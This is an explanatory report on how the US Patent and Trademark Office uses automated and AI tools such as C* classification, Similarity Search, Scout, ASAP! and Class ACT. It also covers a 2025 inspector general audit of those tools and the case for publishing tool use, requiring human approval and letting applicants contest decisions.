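# Government AI Tools: Publishing Their Use, Requiring Human Approval and Letting People Challenge Decisions

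## Automated tools in government decisions: publication, human approval and the right to challenge

Public agencies use software to sort, score and summarise applications for things such as patents, welfare benefits and medical cover, to draft replies, and in some cases to make the decision. Some of the tools rank or label documents, and others are generative AI models, which produce text or images on request. The policy debate is about how much an agency should tell the public about a tool, whether an official has to approve what it produces, and how the people affected can dispute the result. In the United States, federal agencies publish lists of their automated systems, called AI inventories. The trade news outlet GovExec (2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services alone listed 447 active uses, up from 271 in 2024. Agencies classed 445 of the uses they reported as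 high-impact AI, the federal category that must meet extra safeguards.

### One application at the patent office

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has used machine learning for years and gives its decisions in writing, so following a single application shows fairly clearly where a tool can affect the decision.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from filing. The applicant submits a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which define what the patent would cover. Once the application is complete, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) classifies it by technology and sends it to an examiner, who decides whether it meets the legal tests. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier public information, such as patents and technical literature) and assesses whether the claimed invention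 is new, non-obvious, useful, clearly described and legally eligible for a patent. The examiner then sends a written decision, called an office action, with reasons for any rejection. The applicant can amend the claims or argue against the rejection, but must answer every ground for it, according to USPTO's guide for applicants. A second office action may be "final", which limits the applicant's options, but the applicant can still request more examination or appeal to the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board and later to the courts. If the claims pass, the office sends a notice of allowance and issues the patent when the applicant pays the fee. In fiscal year 2024 the office received about 527,000 new applications and employed 8,944 examiners, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

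Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on a fishing lure with a small radio transmitter inside. USPTO contractors first assign the application codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification, perhaps one for artificial bait and one for radio transmission. These codes can be very narrow. A23G 9/086, for example, covers making ice cream in batches in a rotating container that holds a coolant. Software then adds a label, C* (read "C-star"), to any code that covers something the inventor specifically claimed. The office uses the starred codes to route the application and set the examiner's time, according to *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The office had also planned to have software choose the codes, but it halted that rollout and had not released the replacement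 by August 2024.

Starring a code on a patent application can affect which examiner gets it and how much time they have, before anyone has judged whether the invention deserves a patent. In an example from GAO, one examiner might get 16.6 hours for an application on fishing lures and 27.7 hours for one on satellite communication. If the software stars a lure application's radio code but not its bait code, the application could go to an examiner with more time and a different technical background. In Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, the USPTO's patent chief at the time described a system that compares each application's codes with a profile of the technologies each examiner has worked on.

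For the next step, the search, examiners have had a feature called Similarity Search since September 2022. The examiner selects some text from the application, such as the abstract, and a trained model returns a list of similar patent documents. USPTO lets examiners use or ignore the results and presents the feature as an addition to their other search tools. But the list can still determine whether a patent is granted. Suppose a patent from 1987 already shows a lure with a transmitter. An examiner who finds it will reject the claim as not new, but one who never sees it may well grant the patent. The freedom to ignore results doesn't prevent this error, because examiners can't consider a document that no search has shown them.

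Then the examiner writes the office action. A primary examiner must approve a junior examiner's action before it goes out, while primary examiners sign their own. *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (Snell & Wilmer, 2026), a law firm's summary of a USPTO webinar, reported that in April 2026 examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. The tools have since moved closer to the decision. In September the office's chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, said that an AI plugin had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners and that the office was looking at tools to draft office actions (Will, 2026, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). A summary does not decide the application, but reading it first may change what an examiner looks for.

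### Who decides, and when a person looks

A decision is automated if a system's output takes legal effect without a person adopting it first. If a computer stops a benefit payment overnight, the decision is automated even if a caseworker answers the claimant's call the next morning. A decision-support tool, such as Similarity Search, gives its output (a ranking, score, summary or draft) to an official, who makes the decision.

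The C* label has no legal effect on the inventor's rights, yet it starts to shape the case before anyone has adopted it, so it fits neither description well. In 2021 slides for its public advisory committee, USPTO (2021) described two checks by people after classification. Staff looked at a limited sample of applications straight away, and an examiner who received an application could challenge its classification. Both are human review, in which a person reconsiders something after the fact, usually because someone has asked. Human approval requires a person to adopt the output before it takes effect, as a primary examiner does by signing an office action.

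When an official must approve a tool's output, a wrong output has no effect unless the official approves it, even if nobody complains. With only later review, the error stands until someone notices it, and people seldom look for errors in a process they have never heard of. In Commerce OIG's survey, which about a fifth of examiners completed, only 56 percent of respondents knew that AI applied the C* label.

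An official who adopts nearly all of a tool's outputs, though, may be approving them as a formality, leaving the tool to make decisions that are legally the official's. But a high rate of agreement does not prove this. If a tool gets 950 of 1,000 applications right, an official who checks perfectly will adopt those 950 outputs and overturn the other 50, an agreement rate of 95 percent. An official who adopts 998 has let at least 48 errors through. Both officials agree with the tool almost all the time, so telling them apart requires finding out how often the tool is wrong, for example by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing its output.

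Ordinary factors often push an official towards the 998. One is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Another is workload. The USPTO measures examiners' output in units called counts. A first office action earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn at most 0.5, and examiners in GAO's focus groups said that they put the number of applications ahead of the quality of the review. The pressure has since grown. GAO's November 2026 report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, put the backlog of unexamined applications at about 756,000 and said the office was trying to reduce it by giving each examiner more applications, providing less training and using AI search more widely.

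None of this shows that examiners accept search results without checking them, and some seem to distrust them. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) quotes a commenter who said that examiners had repeatedly told management the AI search was ineffective. But a rule that the examiner decides only establishes who is responsible. How much the examiner actually decides depends on the time available and how much work it takes to disagree. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new one, a tired official has a reason to accept.

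### Three questions to ask of any system

Anyone trying to judge an agency's tool can ask:

- What does the agency publish about it, and when?
- Who must approve its output before that output takes effect?
- What can the affected person contest?

Agencies can publish their use of AI tools in different levels of detail. An applicant may learn from an AI inventory or register that the office owns a search tool. A rollout record is more specific. It is a dated public statement of which tool is in use, for which task, by which staff and under which rules, so the applicant can work out whether the tool was in use on the day of the search. A note in the person's own file is more specific still, and the USPTO makes one for its search tools. Under USPTO's *New Artificial Intelligence Functionality in PE2E Search* (2022), any use of Similarity Search appears in the search history in the application's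 file. For a related feature, "More Like This", USPTO (2022) gave the purpose of the record as "clear notice" to the public that AI had performed part of the search. Under a memo of October 2025 (USPTO, 2025), examiners must record the query and the results, and it is improper to note only that they used a tool. The inventor of the lure can therefore find out what the examiner asked the model. The office gave outsiders only limited notice about the C* label, so the same case contains much less information about that tool.

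Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand its basis, dispute it and have it corrected. A formal right of appeal does little for someone who does not know there is a decision to appeal or cannot tell what it was based on.

People cannot dispute the use of a tool they do not know about, so the right to challenge depends on publication. Publication matters less where an official gives full reasons, because a person can then challenge the result without challenging the tool. For example, the lure's inventor does not need to know how the examiner found the 1987 patent to argue that it describes something different. The office action has to set out the reasons, and USPTO instructs examiners to give all of them the first time. Reasons help much less when the problem is a routing error or a gap in the search. A rival who thinks the office should never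 have granted the lure patent will care most about what the search missed, and the recorded query is the useful evidence for that.

An accurate inventory may also come out too late to help an applicant. An application normally lapses six months after a final rejection unless the applicant takes effective action in response, and the inventory may not come out until the following year.

Human approval also depends on publication, since outsiders can check an agency's promise of human sign-off only if they know who signs, how long that person has and how often they disagree with the tool. Approval can help people challenge decisions, because an official who has adopted an output ought to be able to explain it, whereas no one may ever have known the reason for an automated decision. Challenges give both the agency and the public evidence they need about how often the tool is wrong. An agency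 that receives no complaints can't tell from that alone whether its tool is good or its applicants are uninformed.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons to withhold

Disclosure makes challenges possible and also lets outsiders find faults that the agency has missed. The USPTO sends some applicants an Automated Search Results Notice, which lists documents found by its AI search. One attorney quoted by IPWatchdog judged three of the ten documents on such a list "at best tangentially relevant" and the other seven far from relevant. A single list is weak evidence about the tool, but the attorney could check it only because the office had sent it. Disclosure also matters for public trust. USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) warned that AI systems can undermine trust, even with proper safeguards, if they are opaque and escape human oversight. Disclosure is also fairer to applicants,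 because a company whose lawyers follow USPTO webinars will otherwise hear about a new tool long before an inventor who files alone.

Agencies have serious reasons for withholding details about their tools, and perhaps the strongest is that people who know how a system scores them can game it. An applicant who knew what the similarity model responds to might describe the lure in odd vocabulary to keep the 1987 patent off the list. The risk is greater in fraud detection, because a dishonest claimant could use a published threshold to work out how much is safe to claim. This is a reason to withhold weights and thresholds, but it rarely justifies hiding that a tool exists or what it is for.

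Publishing a detailed description of a system also raises security concerns, because it helps anyone who wants to attack the system. Patent offices also have a legal duty to keep pending applications confidential. The USPTO cited this duty when it described the safeguards on its automated search, National Law Review reported. A search query made from an unpublished application could reveal the invention, so an office may have to delay publishing even a good record.

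Agencies buy many of their tools from vendors, and a vendor that expects disclosure to reveal its methods to competitors may charge more or decline to bid. United States freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets for similar reasons. An agency has much more room to bargain over disclosure before it signs the contract than afterwards.

The work of publishing is a fair objection. Someone has to write each entry and revise it whenever the model changes, and in a department with several hundred uses, this takes staff away from other work. An outdated entry can also mislead people more than a missing one. These are good reasons to write brief entries for minor office software and fuller ones for tools used in people's cases.

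Officials also want room for internal deliberation. They need to test tools and write frankly about what went wrong, and they would probably write fewer memos if every memo on a prototype became public. Freedom-of-information law also protects much of this material. The argument is strong for a trial on old files but much weaker once officials use the tool on live applications.

Much useful disclosure raises none of these objections. The USPTO has said that its automated search model learned from public patent texts, classifications, citations and human ratings of similarity, and that it left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners because they might introduce bias. Applicants can learn something from that description, while it gives attackers and rival vendors almost no useful information. It is harder to decide whether to publish error rates and test results. Outsiders need them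 to tell whether an official is checking the tool's outputs or just adopting 998 of every 1,000, but they may also show people who want to cheat where the tool is weak.

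## The patent office's classification and search tools, and the 2025 audit

In March 2024 the Commerce Department's inspector general began auditing two USPTO tools: the software that puts the C* label on applications, and the AI features that help examiners search for prior art. By July 2024 the office had spent about $78.2 million on them. The inspector general's report, *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), found that the office had no way to determine whether either tool would achieve its goals.

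### How an application gets its codes

The Cooperative Patent Classification, a joint scheme of USPTO and the European Patent Office, is hierarchical. In the ice-cream code A23G 9/086, A stands for human necessities, A23 for the treatment of foods and A23G for a group of products that includes ice cream. The remaining digits narrow the group to one way of making ice cream. One application can have dozens of codes, because its description usually covers more than the claimed invention. The lure application might describe a battery, a waterproof seal and a phone app, yet claim only a lure with a transmitter inside. Only the codes that match the claims should get a C*.

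USPTO designed one tool to handle both the codes and the labels. A new application goes through these steps:

1. USPTO receives a utility application (one for how an invention works, not how it looks) and has to classify it in full straight away.
2. Contractors assign the codes, a job that USPTO had wanted the tool to do by analysing the text with machine learning.
3. The software adds the C* labels. Every application needs at least one starred code.
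4. USPTO uses the starred codes to choose an examiner and set the examiner's hours.
5. An examiner who thinks a star is missing or misplaced can submit a challenge, asking the office to add or remove it. Primary examiners have a duty to review the original classification personally.

USPTO's own IT staff built the first version of the tool. It performed poorly and was hard to maintain, so the office stopped rolling out code assignment and, in October 2022, awarded a contract for a better version.

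Public statements do not make clear what happened next. In March 2025 the office told the auditors that it had explored tests comparing the software with contractors, whom it described as the current solution. Slides for a webinar that June listed automatic classification among the office's current AI tools (USPTO, 2025). These statements could both be true if the office switched from contractors to the software that spring, or if it was counting the starring as automatic classification. An inventor who filed in May could not have told from these statements whether a person or a model had chosen the codes.

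### Two ways to search by resemblance

Examiners use both AI search features through their search software, Patents End-to-End. With More Like This Document, the examiner picks a document from existing search results as an "anchor", and an algorithm lists similar ones, including foreign patents. The inspector general dates the feature to October 2021, but USPTO began giving it to a subset of examiners in March 2020, according to IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025). Some examiners may therefore have had it for a year and a half before its official deployment.

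Similarity Search, the later of the two, doesn't need an anchor because it starts from the text of the application. An examiner can also use the tools together. Running Similarity Search on the lure's abstract might find a 1995 patent for a lure with a light in it. Using that patent as the anchor for More Like This Document might then find the 1987 patent for a lure with a transmitter.

Both features search for documents that resemble an application, but resemblance is not quite the legal test for a patent. A very similar document can lack the one element that makes the invention new, and a model can miss a document that describes the same invention in very different words. The examiner has to read the results and, when they seem inadequate, search in another way.

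### What the auditors examined

USPTO had six AI tools in use when the audit began. The auditors chose two as case studies by judgement, not at random, so the findings don't necessarily apply to the other four. They compared the office's management of the tools with six practices from GAO's June 2021 framework for federal AI. To do this, they read design documents and contracts, interviewed officials and surveyed examiners.

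USPTO set its first goals for both tools in 2019, before the framework came out, so judging the office by it may seem unfair. The auditors blamed some of the problems on how new AI was and how little government-wide guidance existed, but they also noted that earlier sources contained similar practices, including a 2016 federal circular on managing information and a 2010 software standard. When the audit started, USPTO raised no concerns about using the framework. Most of what the auditors asked for, such as a measurable target, is normal for any large software project.

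In August 2024 the auditors sent a survey to 8,805 examiners, and 1,822 completed it. Among respondents who had used the search features, 40 percent were satisfied with More Like This Document and 36 percent with Similarity Search. The auditors warned that they could not generalise the results to all examiners because so few had responded.

Of the examiners who responded, 56 percent, or about 1,020, knew that AI applied the C* label. The response rate was so low that this percentage is nearly useless as an estimate for the whole office. If none of the other 7,000 examiners knew, the true share would be 12 percent, and if all of them knew, it would be 91 percent. But whatever the others knew, roughly 800 respondents did not know, and that is a lot of people to leave uninformed about software that helps decide which cases they get.

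The satisfaction figures are less reliable. Examiners with complaints may have been more likely to respond, which would lower the figures. The auditors also reported only the share who were satisfied, so the rest could include many examiners with no strong opinion.

Examiners' lack of awareness was partly the office's choice. A USPTO official told the auditors that the patents side of the agency had made a business decision to keep the classification tool's audience small. The office consulted examiners about this tool only once it had a prototype, and it had not yet asked them about the new version. It also did not seek examiners' views before developing the search features, although they were the main users. Examiners can challenge a misplaced star without knowing that software put it there, but knowing would give them a better idea of which mistakes to look for.

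### No measure of success

USPTO never decided what would count as success for either tool. An early business case for the classification tool proposed that "less than X% of the documents require a C* challenge", but the office never replaced the X with a number.

Even with a number, this would have been a weak measure, because it counts only the errors that examiners notice and report. If 1,000 out of 10,000 applications had a wrong star and examiners challenged one in five of those, the challenge rate would be 2 percent, while the error rate would be 10 percent. The measure also did not cover the tool's other intended function, assigning the codes. In 2022 the office wrote new success measures for the replacement, but one was "An overall efficient and cost-effective system", with no cost or level of efficiency to test it against.

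USPTO tracked how many examiners used the search features but not whether their searches improved. An official told the auditors that success had broadly meant releasing the tool. Officials also said that the director at the time had ordered it and that the office expected to put both tools into operation quickly. USPTO spent $71.5 million on the search tool, or roughly $8,000 per examiner, and $6.7 million on the classification tool.

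The office has since given a figure that comes closer to measuring results. National Law Review's *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025) reported that Jamie Holcombe, then chief information officer, had credited Similarity Search with 30 percent of references, the earlier documents that an examiner relies on. This suggests that examiners find some of the output useful, but they might have found many of the same documents with keywords. Some technology groups were also required to use AI search by then, which makes usage figures weaker evidence that examiners find it helpful.

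The goals were so vague that the auditors could not trace the tools' technical specifications back to them. USPTO said it used similarity models because they "address issues of breadth and depth", but it had set no measurable objective for either. If it had wanted examiners to find more foreign patents, for example, it could have specified which countries' documents the model had to cover, then counted how many of those documents examiners cited.

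USPTO also had no risk management plan specific to AI. It relied on the approval that every federal IT system needs before it can operate, which focuses on cybersecurity and privacy. A search model that never returns the 1987 lure patent could easily pass that review if it were secure and leaked no data, even though it would lead the office to grant a patent it should have refused.

### What the public could see and use

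USPTO gave little notice of the classification tool and decided not to seek public feedback on it. The auditors argued that although applicants never operate the tool, they should know about it because it affects their applications.

The search features also raised a legal problem. Federal law requires USPTO to make its automated search systems available for public use. The office had announced that it would release these features, and one of its first goals for the tool was to deliver prior art to applicants as well as examiners, but it had not released them at the time of the audit.

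This also makes the office's record of searches less useful. A rival can read the examiner's query but, without access to the tool, can't test whether a better one would have found the 1987 patent. An inventor with access could run the search before filing, find the patent and save the cost of applying.

### Whether the tools led to wrong decisions

The audit covered how USPTO managed its tools, and it contains no evidence that they caused examiners to make wrong decisions. The auditors did not measure how often the software starred the wrong code, and they did not re-examine any patents. The quality of an agency's paperwork does not establish how well its tools work.

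A faulty output also does not always lead to a wrong decision. A misplaced star might send the lure to an examiner with the wrong background and too few hours, but that examiner might still find the 1987 patent and reject the claim. A poor list from Similarity Search does little harm if the examiner also runs a good keyword search, but it does harm if it replaces a search that would have found the document.

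Low satisfaction doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that in one search out of 20, Similarity Search finds a decisive document the examiner would otherwise have missed, and in the other 19 it returns irrelevant results. Many examiners would dislike it, but it would still prevent a fair number of bad patents. On the other hand, for an examiner with a fixed number of hours, reading irrelevant results leaves less time for the rest of the examination. Patent Progress, an advocacy site, quoted GAO's April 2025 report as finding that the AI tools then available "prolong examination time".

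USPTO could learn much more from fairly simple tests. To test the C* label, it could ask experienced staff to assign the stars on a random sample of applications without seeing the software's choices, then compare their choices with the software's. To test search, it could take patents that a court or the appeal board later cancelled because of a document the examiner had missed, and check how often the AI features return that document. It could also give the features to randomly chosen examiners and compare what they find with what examiners without the features find. An official told the auditors that the office had started collecting information on whether the search tool made searches more comprehensive and reduced rework, but had not finished.

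The office's routine quality checks are a poor substitute. A separate team reviews selected office actions for legal errors, and the inspector general audited that team's reviews of continuing applications (broadly, those that follow on from an earlier filing) for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. USPTO did not consistently use the results to improve examination and left certain errors out of its annual performance reports, according to Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The audit did not examine AI, but it covered the years when the search features reached most examiners. If the features had made decisions better or worse, the office's published quality figures might not have shown it.

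### The agency's reply and what has happened since

USPTO's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, replied to the draft audit in March 2025. The office accepted all five recommendations, though Stewart maintained that its AI practices were "among the most robust in the federal government".

On objectives, Stewart wrote that the office builds software using the Agile method, in which teams work in short cycles and adjust their plans as they go. Staff write down the aims of each piece of work and check them off when it is finished, which she said replaces the traditional table linking requirements to goals. The auditors accepted that Agile projects change, but said that some planning still had to come first.

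The most promising part of the reply was that USPTO had explored a classification test in which people would compare the software's codes with contractors' codes and say which they preferred. Such a test would measure preference rather than accuracy, but it would at least compare the tool with what it is meant to replace. However, Stewart said the main purpose of this work was to help people find documents during a search, and a tool could do that well but still send applications to the wrong examiners.

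Her answer on the search features was weaker. She said the office had built in metrics on how examiners used them in patentability decisions, which sounds close to the usage figures the auditors had found inadequate. She also promised to involve users earlier, by putting examiners on development teams and letting members of the public test new features before release.

Stewart wrote that the office had been working on its own AI framework since May 2024 and kept new frontier AI capabilities switched off until staff had reviewed each proposed use. In December 2024, an internal council had scored all the AI risks on the office's register as low. It is unclear what those scores were based on for the two audited tools, since the office had no agreed measure of how well they worked. Stewart also said that USPTO was waiting for new guidance from the Trump administration before deciding on further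 steps. The administration had revoked the previous government's executive order on AI.

All five recommendations were still open on September 30, 2025. That December, Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) repeated the main findings and named reliable AI at USPTO as one of the challenges. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) listed only two of the recommendations as unimplemented as of March 31, 2026, which implies that USPTO had carried out the other three.

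| Recommendation | Status on March 31, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Make sure future AI systems have measurable objectives | No longer listed as open |
| 2. Set measurable objectives for the classification and search tools | Open |
| 3. Involve users and the public earlier in projects | Open |
| 4. Create a risk management plan specific to AI | No longer listed as open |
| 5. Apply AI risk practices to the two audited tools | No longer listed as open |

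USPTO had apparently changed its rules for future tools before setting measurable objectives for the two it had already paid for. Those objectives matter most for judging whether the tools work. None of the five recommendations was to release the search features to the public, so USPTO could close all five without releasing them.

USPTO is relying more on AI before the remaining work is finished. GAO reported wider use of AI search in November 2026, and the office's chief information officer told Will in September that it now has more than 20 AI capabilities. It had six AI tools when the audit began, although the office may not count capabilities and tools in the same way.

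## The patent office's AI rollouts since 2025

Apart from entries in the federal AI inventory, most of what the public knows about USPTO's newer tools comes from press releases, webinars and officials' remarks at conferences. From these, an outsider can put together a rough rollout record for five tools:

| Tool | Public date | Task | Users | Human check | Published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
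| DesignVision | July 17, 2025 | Finds images that resemble a design | Design patent examiners | Examiner judges what it finds | None known |
| Scout | Wide release planned for October 2025 | Answers questions, summarises and drafts text | More than 7,000 staff by September 2026 | Depends on the task | User numbers |
| ASAP! | October 8, 2025 | Lists up to ten earlier documents for an applicant | Applicants who volunteered | List goes out before examination starts | Take-up only |
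| Class ACT | March 19, 2026 | Adds search codes to trademark applications | Trademark staff, applicants and the public | Staff review codes already in use | Speed and volume |
| Examiner agents | Officials discussed them in October 2026 | Not described in detail | Patent examiners | Examiner remains the author | None known |

In April 2026, USPTO published a joke bulletin announcing "MATTHEW", a fictional AI agent that would help examiners decide whether an invention is legally eligible for a patent. OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*, an article for patent lawyers, explained that the joke was about the actor Matthew McConaughey's trademarks and the confused state of eligibility law. The bulletin is easy to mistake for a real announcement because it named two real tools, ASAP! and Class ACT, as MATTHEW's forerunners.

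### DesignVision: image search for designs

A design patent protects how a product looks. If the inventor of the fishing lure also wanted to protect its shape, a design examiner would have to compare the drawings with earlier designs, and keywords don't help much with that. DesignVision lets the examiner search with images instead. The examiner can submit up to seven images, weight each one and select particular visual features, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The search covers more than 80 registers worldwide. USPTO worked on the tool with the information company Clarivate, and the model was trained on tens of millions of images from design applications.

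As with Similarity Search, the examiner decides whether an earlier design defeats the application. The public descriptions are fairly clear about what DesignVision searches, but there seem to be no public figures on how often it finds a relevant earlier design. Jamie Holcombe, then USPTO's chief information officer, suggested in August 2025 that the office might also use DesignVision for trademark logos, according to the trade news outlet MeriTalk. That use would need its own test, since a model that is good at matching product shapes may be poor at matching logos.

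Examiners of ordinary utility patents still have no equivalent. Similarity Search uses only text, as OBWB points out, although a drawing can often show a mechanism better than words. OBWB doubts that DesignVision could help, because it compares appearance and utility patents cover how an invention works. If the 1987 patent showed the lure's transmitter in a drawing but barely mentioned it in the text, an examiner using either tool could easily miss it.

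### Who can use Scout, and for what

Scout is the office's in-house platform for large language models. Staff choose a model from a menu that includes versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, then ask a question or upload a document to ask about. They can also use workspaces that the office has set up for one purpose, such as answering questions about the Manual of Patent Examining Procedure, the rulebook for examiners. Holcombe said that new examiners could ask Scout their questions "without having to bother their supervisory patent examiner".

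Public statements about its release are hard to fit together:

- **June 2025:** Scout had more than 200 users, according to Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025).
- **July to September 2025:** USPTO gave supervisors of patent examiners an approved generative AI tool and asked for feedback, as Snell & Wilmer reported.
- **August 2025:** Holcombe said that the whole office would get Scout in October.
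- **Some time later:** Debbie Stephens, then acting chief information officer, told an industry event that Scout was now out across the agency. In the same talk she called it a "slow roll beta" (a gradual test release) with 2,000 to 3,000 users, MeriTalk reported.
- **April 29, 2026:** Officials told a webinar that patent examiners could not use generative AI for official examination.
- **July 1, 2026:** The trademark side opened Scout to all its staff, including examining attorneys, the lawyers who decide trademark applications.
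- **September 23, 2026:** Stephens said that Scout had more than 7,000 daily and weekly users.

Some of these statements only appear to conflict, because examiners can have a tool without being allowed to use it on a case. An examiner could be allowed to ask Scout which form an applicant should have filed, but not whether a claim is obvious. The supervisors' early access also fits, since they were testing the tool, which may not have been Scout. In March 2026, patent and trademark commissioners said examiners would get new search and pre-examination tools within weeks (Robertson, 2026, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*), but they did not necessarily mean generative tools.

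The claim of an agencywide release is harder to defend. The patents side alone has almost 11,000 employees, according to USPTO's *Barry J. Schindler*, the official biography of its acting commissioner. Staff may have had access to Scout without using it, so the user count doesn't show whether the release was agencywide. But USPTO's *Head of the class*, an article on the July release, says the trademark side opened Scout in stages and included only a small group of examining attorneys before July 1. Stephens may have meant that every part of the agency had some users, but anyone who took her claim literally would have got the date of the attorneys' access wrong.

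The April rule is harder to explain, because by late September an AI plugin separate from Scout had summarised more than 100,000 applications for examiners. Either the rule changed over the summer, or the office does not count reading a summary as official examination. The second explanation is defensible, because the summary is not part of the office action, but it would make the rule much narrower than it sounded. An inventor who received a rejection in August cannot tell from the public statements whether the examiner first read the application or an AI summary of it.

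### What the privacy assessment tells applicants

The most informative public document on Scout is probably USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Unified Generative AI Platform* (2025), signed on October 29. It confirms that the system may hold information about people who file applications and unpublished patent and trademark data. Staff may upload work documents at their discretion, within the office's data policies.

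The assessment is fairly reassuring about leaks, the most urgent worry for an inventor. The models cannot learn from the office's data, and users cannot see what others have entered. The system encrypts the data and logs access to it.

The privacy impact assessment (PIA) is much less useful for finding out what happened in a particular case. Asked how people learn that the system holds their information, the office wrote, "This PIA serves as notice." The lure's inventor is therefore supposed to learn about Scout from the assessment, a fourteen-page form about a system called UGAP-UMACS. Applicants cannot decline to have their information put into Scout or consent to particular uses of it. The office explained that this is because Scout is not the system that first collects the information.

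The lack of a veto is reasonable, because a patent office could hardly function if every applicant chose its software. But applicants could still benefit from knowing that an examiner had used Scout on their application, and the assessment doesn't provide for telling them. The assessment's answer to a question about how the office keeps information accurate covers users' duties, security controls, training and audits of accounts. It doesn't cover whether the models' answers are correct, partly because the form deals with privacy.

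Scout already keeps an audit trail, so USPTO could probably note in an application's file that an examiner had used it, much as the office does for Similarity Search. A short note giving the date and the task would reveal nothing about the invention.

### ASAP!: a search sent to the applicant

The Automated Search Pilot, or ASAP!, gave applicants AI search results before an examiner started work. The software used an application's classification codes, description, claims and abstract to search American and foreign patent documents. It ranked up to ten documents in the Automated Search Results Notice, which had no legal effect and required no reply. If the 1987 patent appeared on the list, the lure's inventor could narrow the claim, put off examination or give up before paying for more legal work.

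USPTO planned to accept at least 1,600 applications into its AI pilot by April 2026, or 200 in each of the technology centers that examine utility patents, according to S&P Global (2025). The pilot later had 3,200 places. By April 16, 2026, the office had received 169 petitions to join and granted 76, enough to fill 2.4 percent of the places, IPWatchdog reported. The office had waived the $450 fee in March, and it also extended the deadline to June 1.

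The pilot drew 169 petitions for 3,200 places, which suggests that it closed for lack of interest. OBWB drew the same conclusion from the office granting only 76 of those petitions, but that is weaker evidence because the share granted mostly reflects the office's entry rules and how fast it handled petitions. Mondaq noted, for instance, that applicants had to file an original application, not one continuing an earlier case.

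Several things could explain the low take-up. Patent attorneys told S&P Global that they worried about transparency, and one commenter quoted by IPWatchdog complained that the office had published far too little about its methods. For most of the pilot, applicants also had to pay to receive a list of possible reasons to reject their applications. Some lawyers would rather run their own search and keep the results private.

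OBWB found that the office had published little about the pilot after it closed. It was unclear whether the pilot had used the same model as Similarity Search. The 76 applications averaged fewer than ten per center, too few to compare technologies, but USPTO could still get a rough overall result by counting how many notices listed a document that the examiner later relied on in a rejection. If half of them did, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The applicants were volunteers, so the result might not hold for everyone, but it would be far better evidence than one attorney's complaint about ten documents.

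### Class ACT: codes first, review later

Trademark searches depend on codes. Suppose the inventor applies to register the name "Kwik Katch" with a picture of a fish. The application needs an international class for the goods (fishing tackle is in class 28), a design search code for the fish, and a "pseudo mark", which gives the ordinary spelling, "quick catch". Without the pseudo mark, an examining attorney reviewing a rival's application for "Quick Catch" might miss the earlier one.

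Staff used to add these codes themselves, and a surge in applications had stretched the wait to about five months. Class ACT, short for Trademark Classification Agentic Codification Tool, adds them in minutes or seconds, according to USPTO (2026). It had processed more than 67,000 filings by the April webinar, about six weeks after its release, and 250,000 according to the office's July article.

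Accounts differ on whether a person sees the codes before they take effect. IPWatchdog reported that examining attorneys review the output "before it becomes operative". USPTO said in its press release that people still review the information but that it reaches examining attorneys and the public "almost instantly". The July article says that the tool made applications in the queue searchable immediately. These accounts agree only if "operative" refers to a later formal step. For searches, the codes take effect before a person reviews them, so they do not need human approval first.

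If Class ACT turned "Kwik Katch" into "quick patch", a rival searching that week could miss the application, settle on the name "Quick Catch" and pay for packaging. The rival would have no notice that software had written the code and no proceeding in which to dispute it. But under the old system the application might have had no pseudo mark for five months, and the rival would have missed it anyway. Releasing the codes straight away is probably better, as long as staff actually check them and searchers can tell which ones are still unchecked.

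The public statements leave out how soon the review happens, whether it covers every application and how often staff change a code. A senior adviser at the office called the tool's accuracy high but gave no figure. Accuracy is easier to measure for classification than for a patent search because, as IPWatchdog observed, classification is a bounded task with outputs that people can verify. If reviewers recorded each correction, the office would get an error rate with almost no extra work. A 2 percent error rate, for example, would mean 5,000 faulty records among the first 250,000 applications.

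Class ACT also suggests a description of the mark and a statement of its colours to applicants. They can accept or change this text before filing, so a person does approve this part of the tool's output.

### The April promise and the October agents

The April webinar included four guardrails for generative AI in patent examination:

- Examiners remain the authors of record and make the final decisions.
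- Examiners can trace every AI suggestion to specific sources.
- The tool runs in a secure, authorised environment.
- The system is explainable and auditable.

For the following 12 months, the patents side planned narrow pilots, designed by examiners and run in isolated environments. They would start with outlines of what a claim means, summaries of inventions, tables matching parts of a claim to passages in earlier documents, and analysis of eligibility. USPTO promised not to expand the tools without clear evidence of quality gains. In slides from June 2025, it described a bigger long-term aim of using AI to turn an examiner's notes on the law and the prior art into a complete office action.

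The guardrail on sources should help examiners catch many invented facts, because they can look up the passage behind each sentence. It helps much less with omissions. Suppose the lure application defines "transmitter" to include a passive tag with no battery, and the summary leaves the definition out. Every sentence could have a correct source, and the examiner could still search only for lures with batteries. Keeping the examiner as author doesn't solve this unless the examiner also reads the full description.

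The office planned to judge the pilots by time saved on routine work, the clarity of first office actions, examiner satisfaction, and changes in what happens after a final rejection, including how many applicants request continued examination. None of these directly measures whether the decisions are correct. Time saved and examiner satisfaction are useful to know but don't measure quality. A fall in requests for continued examination could mean that examiners were explaining their rejections better, or that they were granting patents they should have refused.

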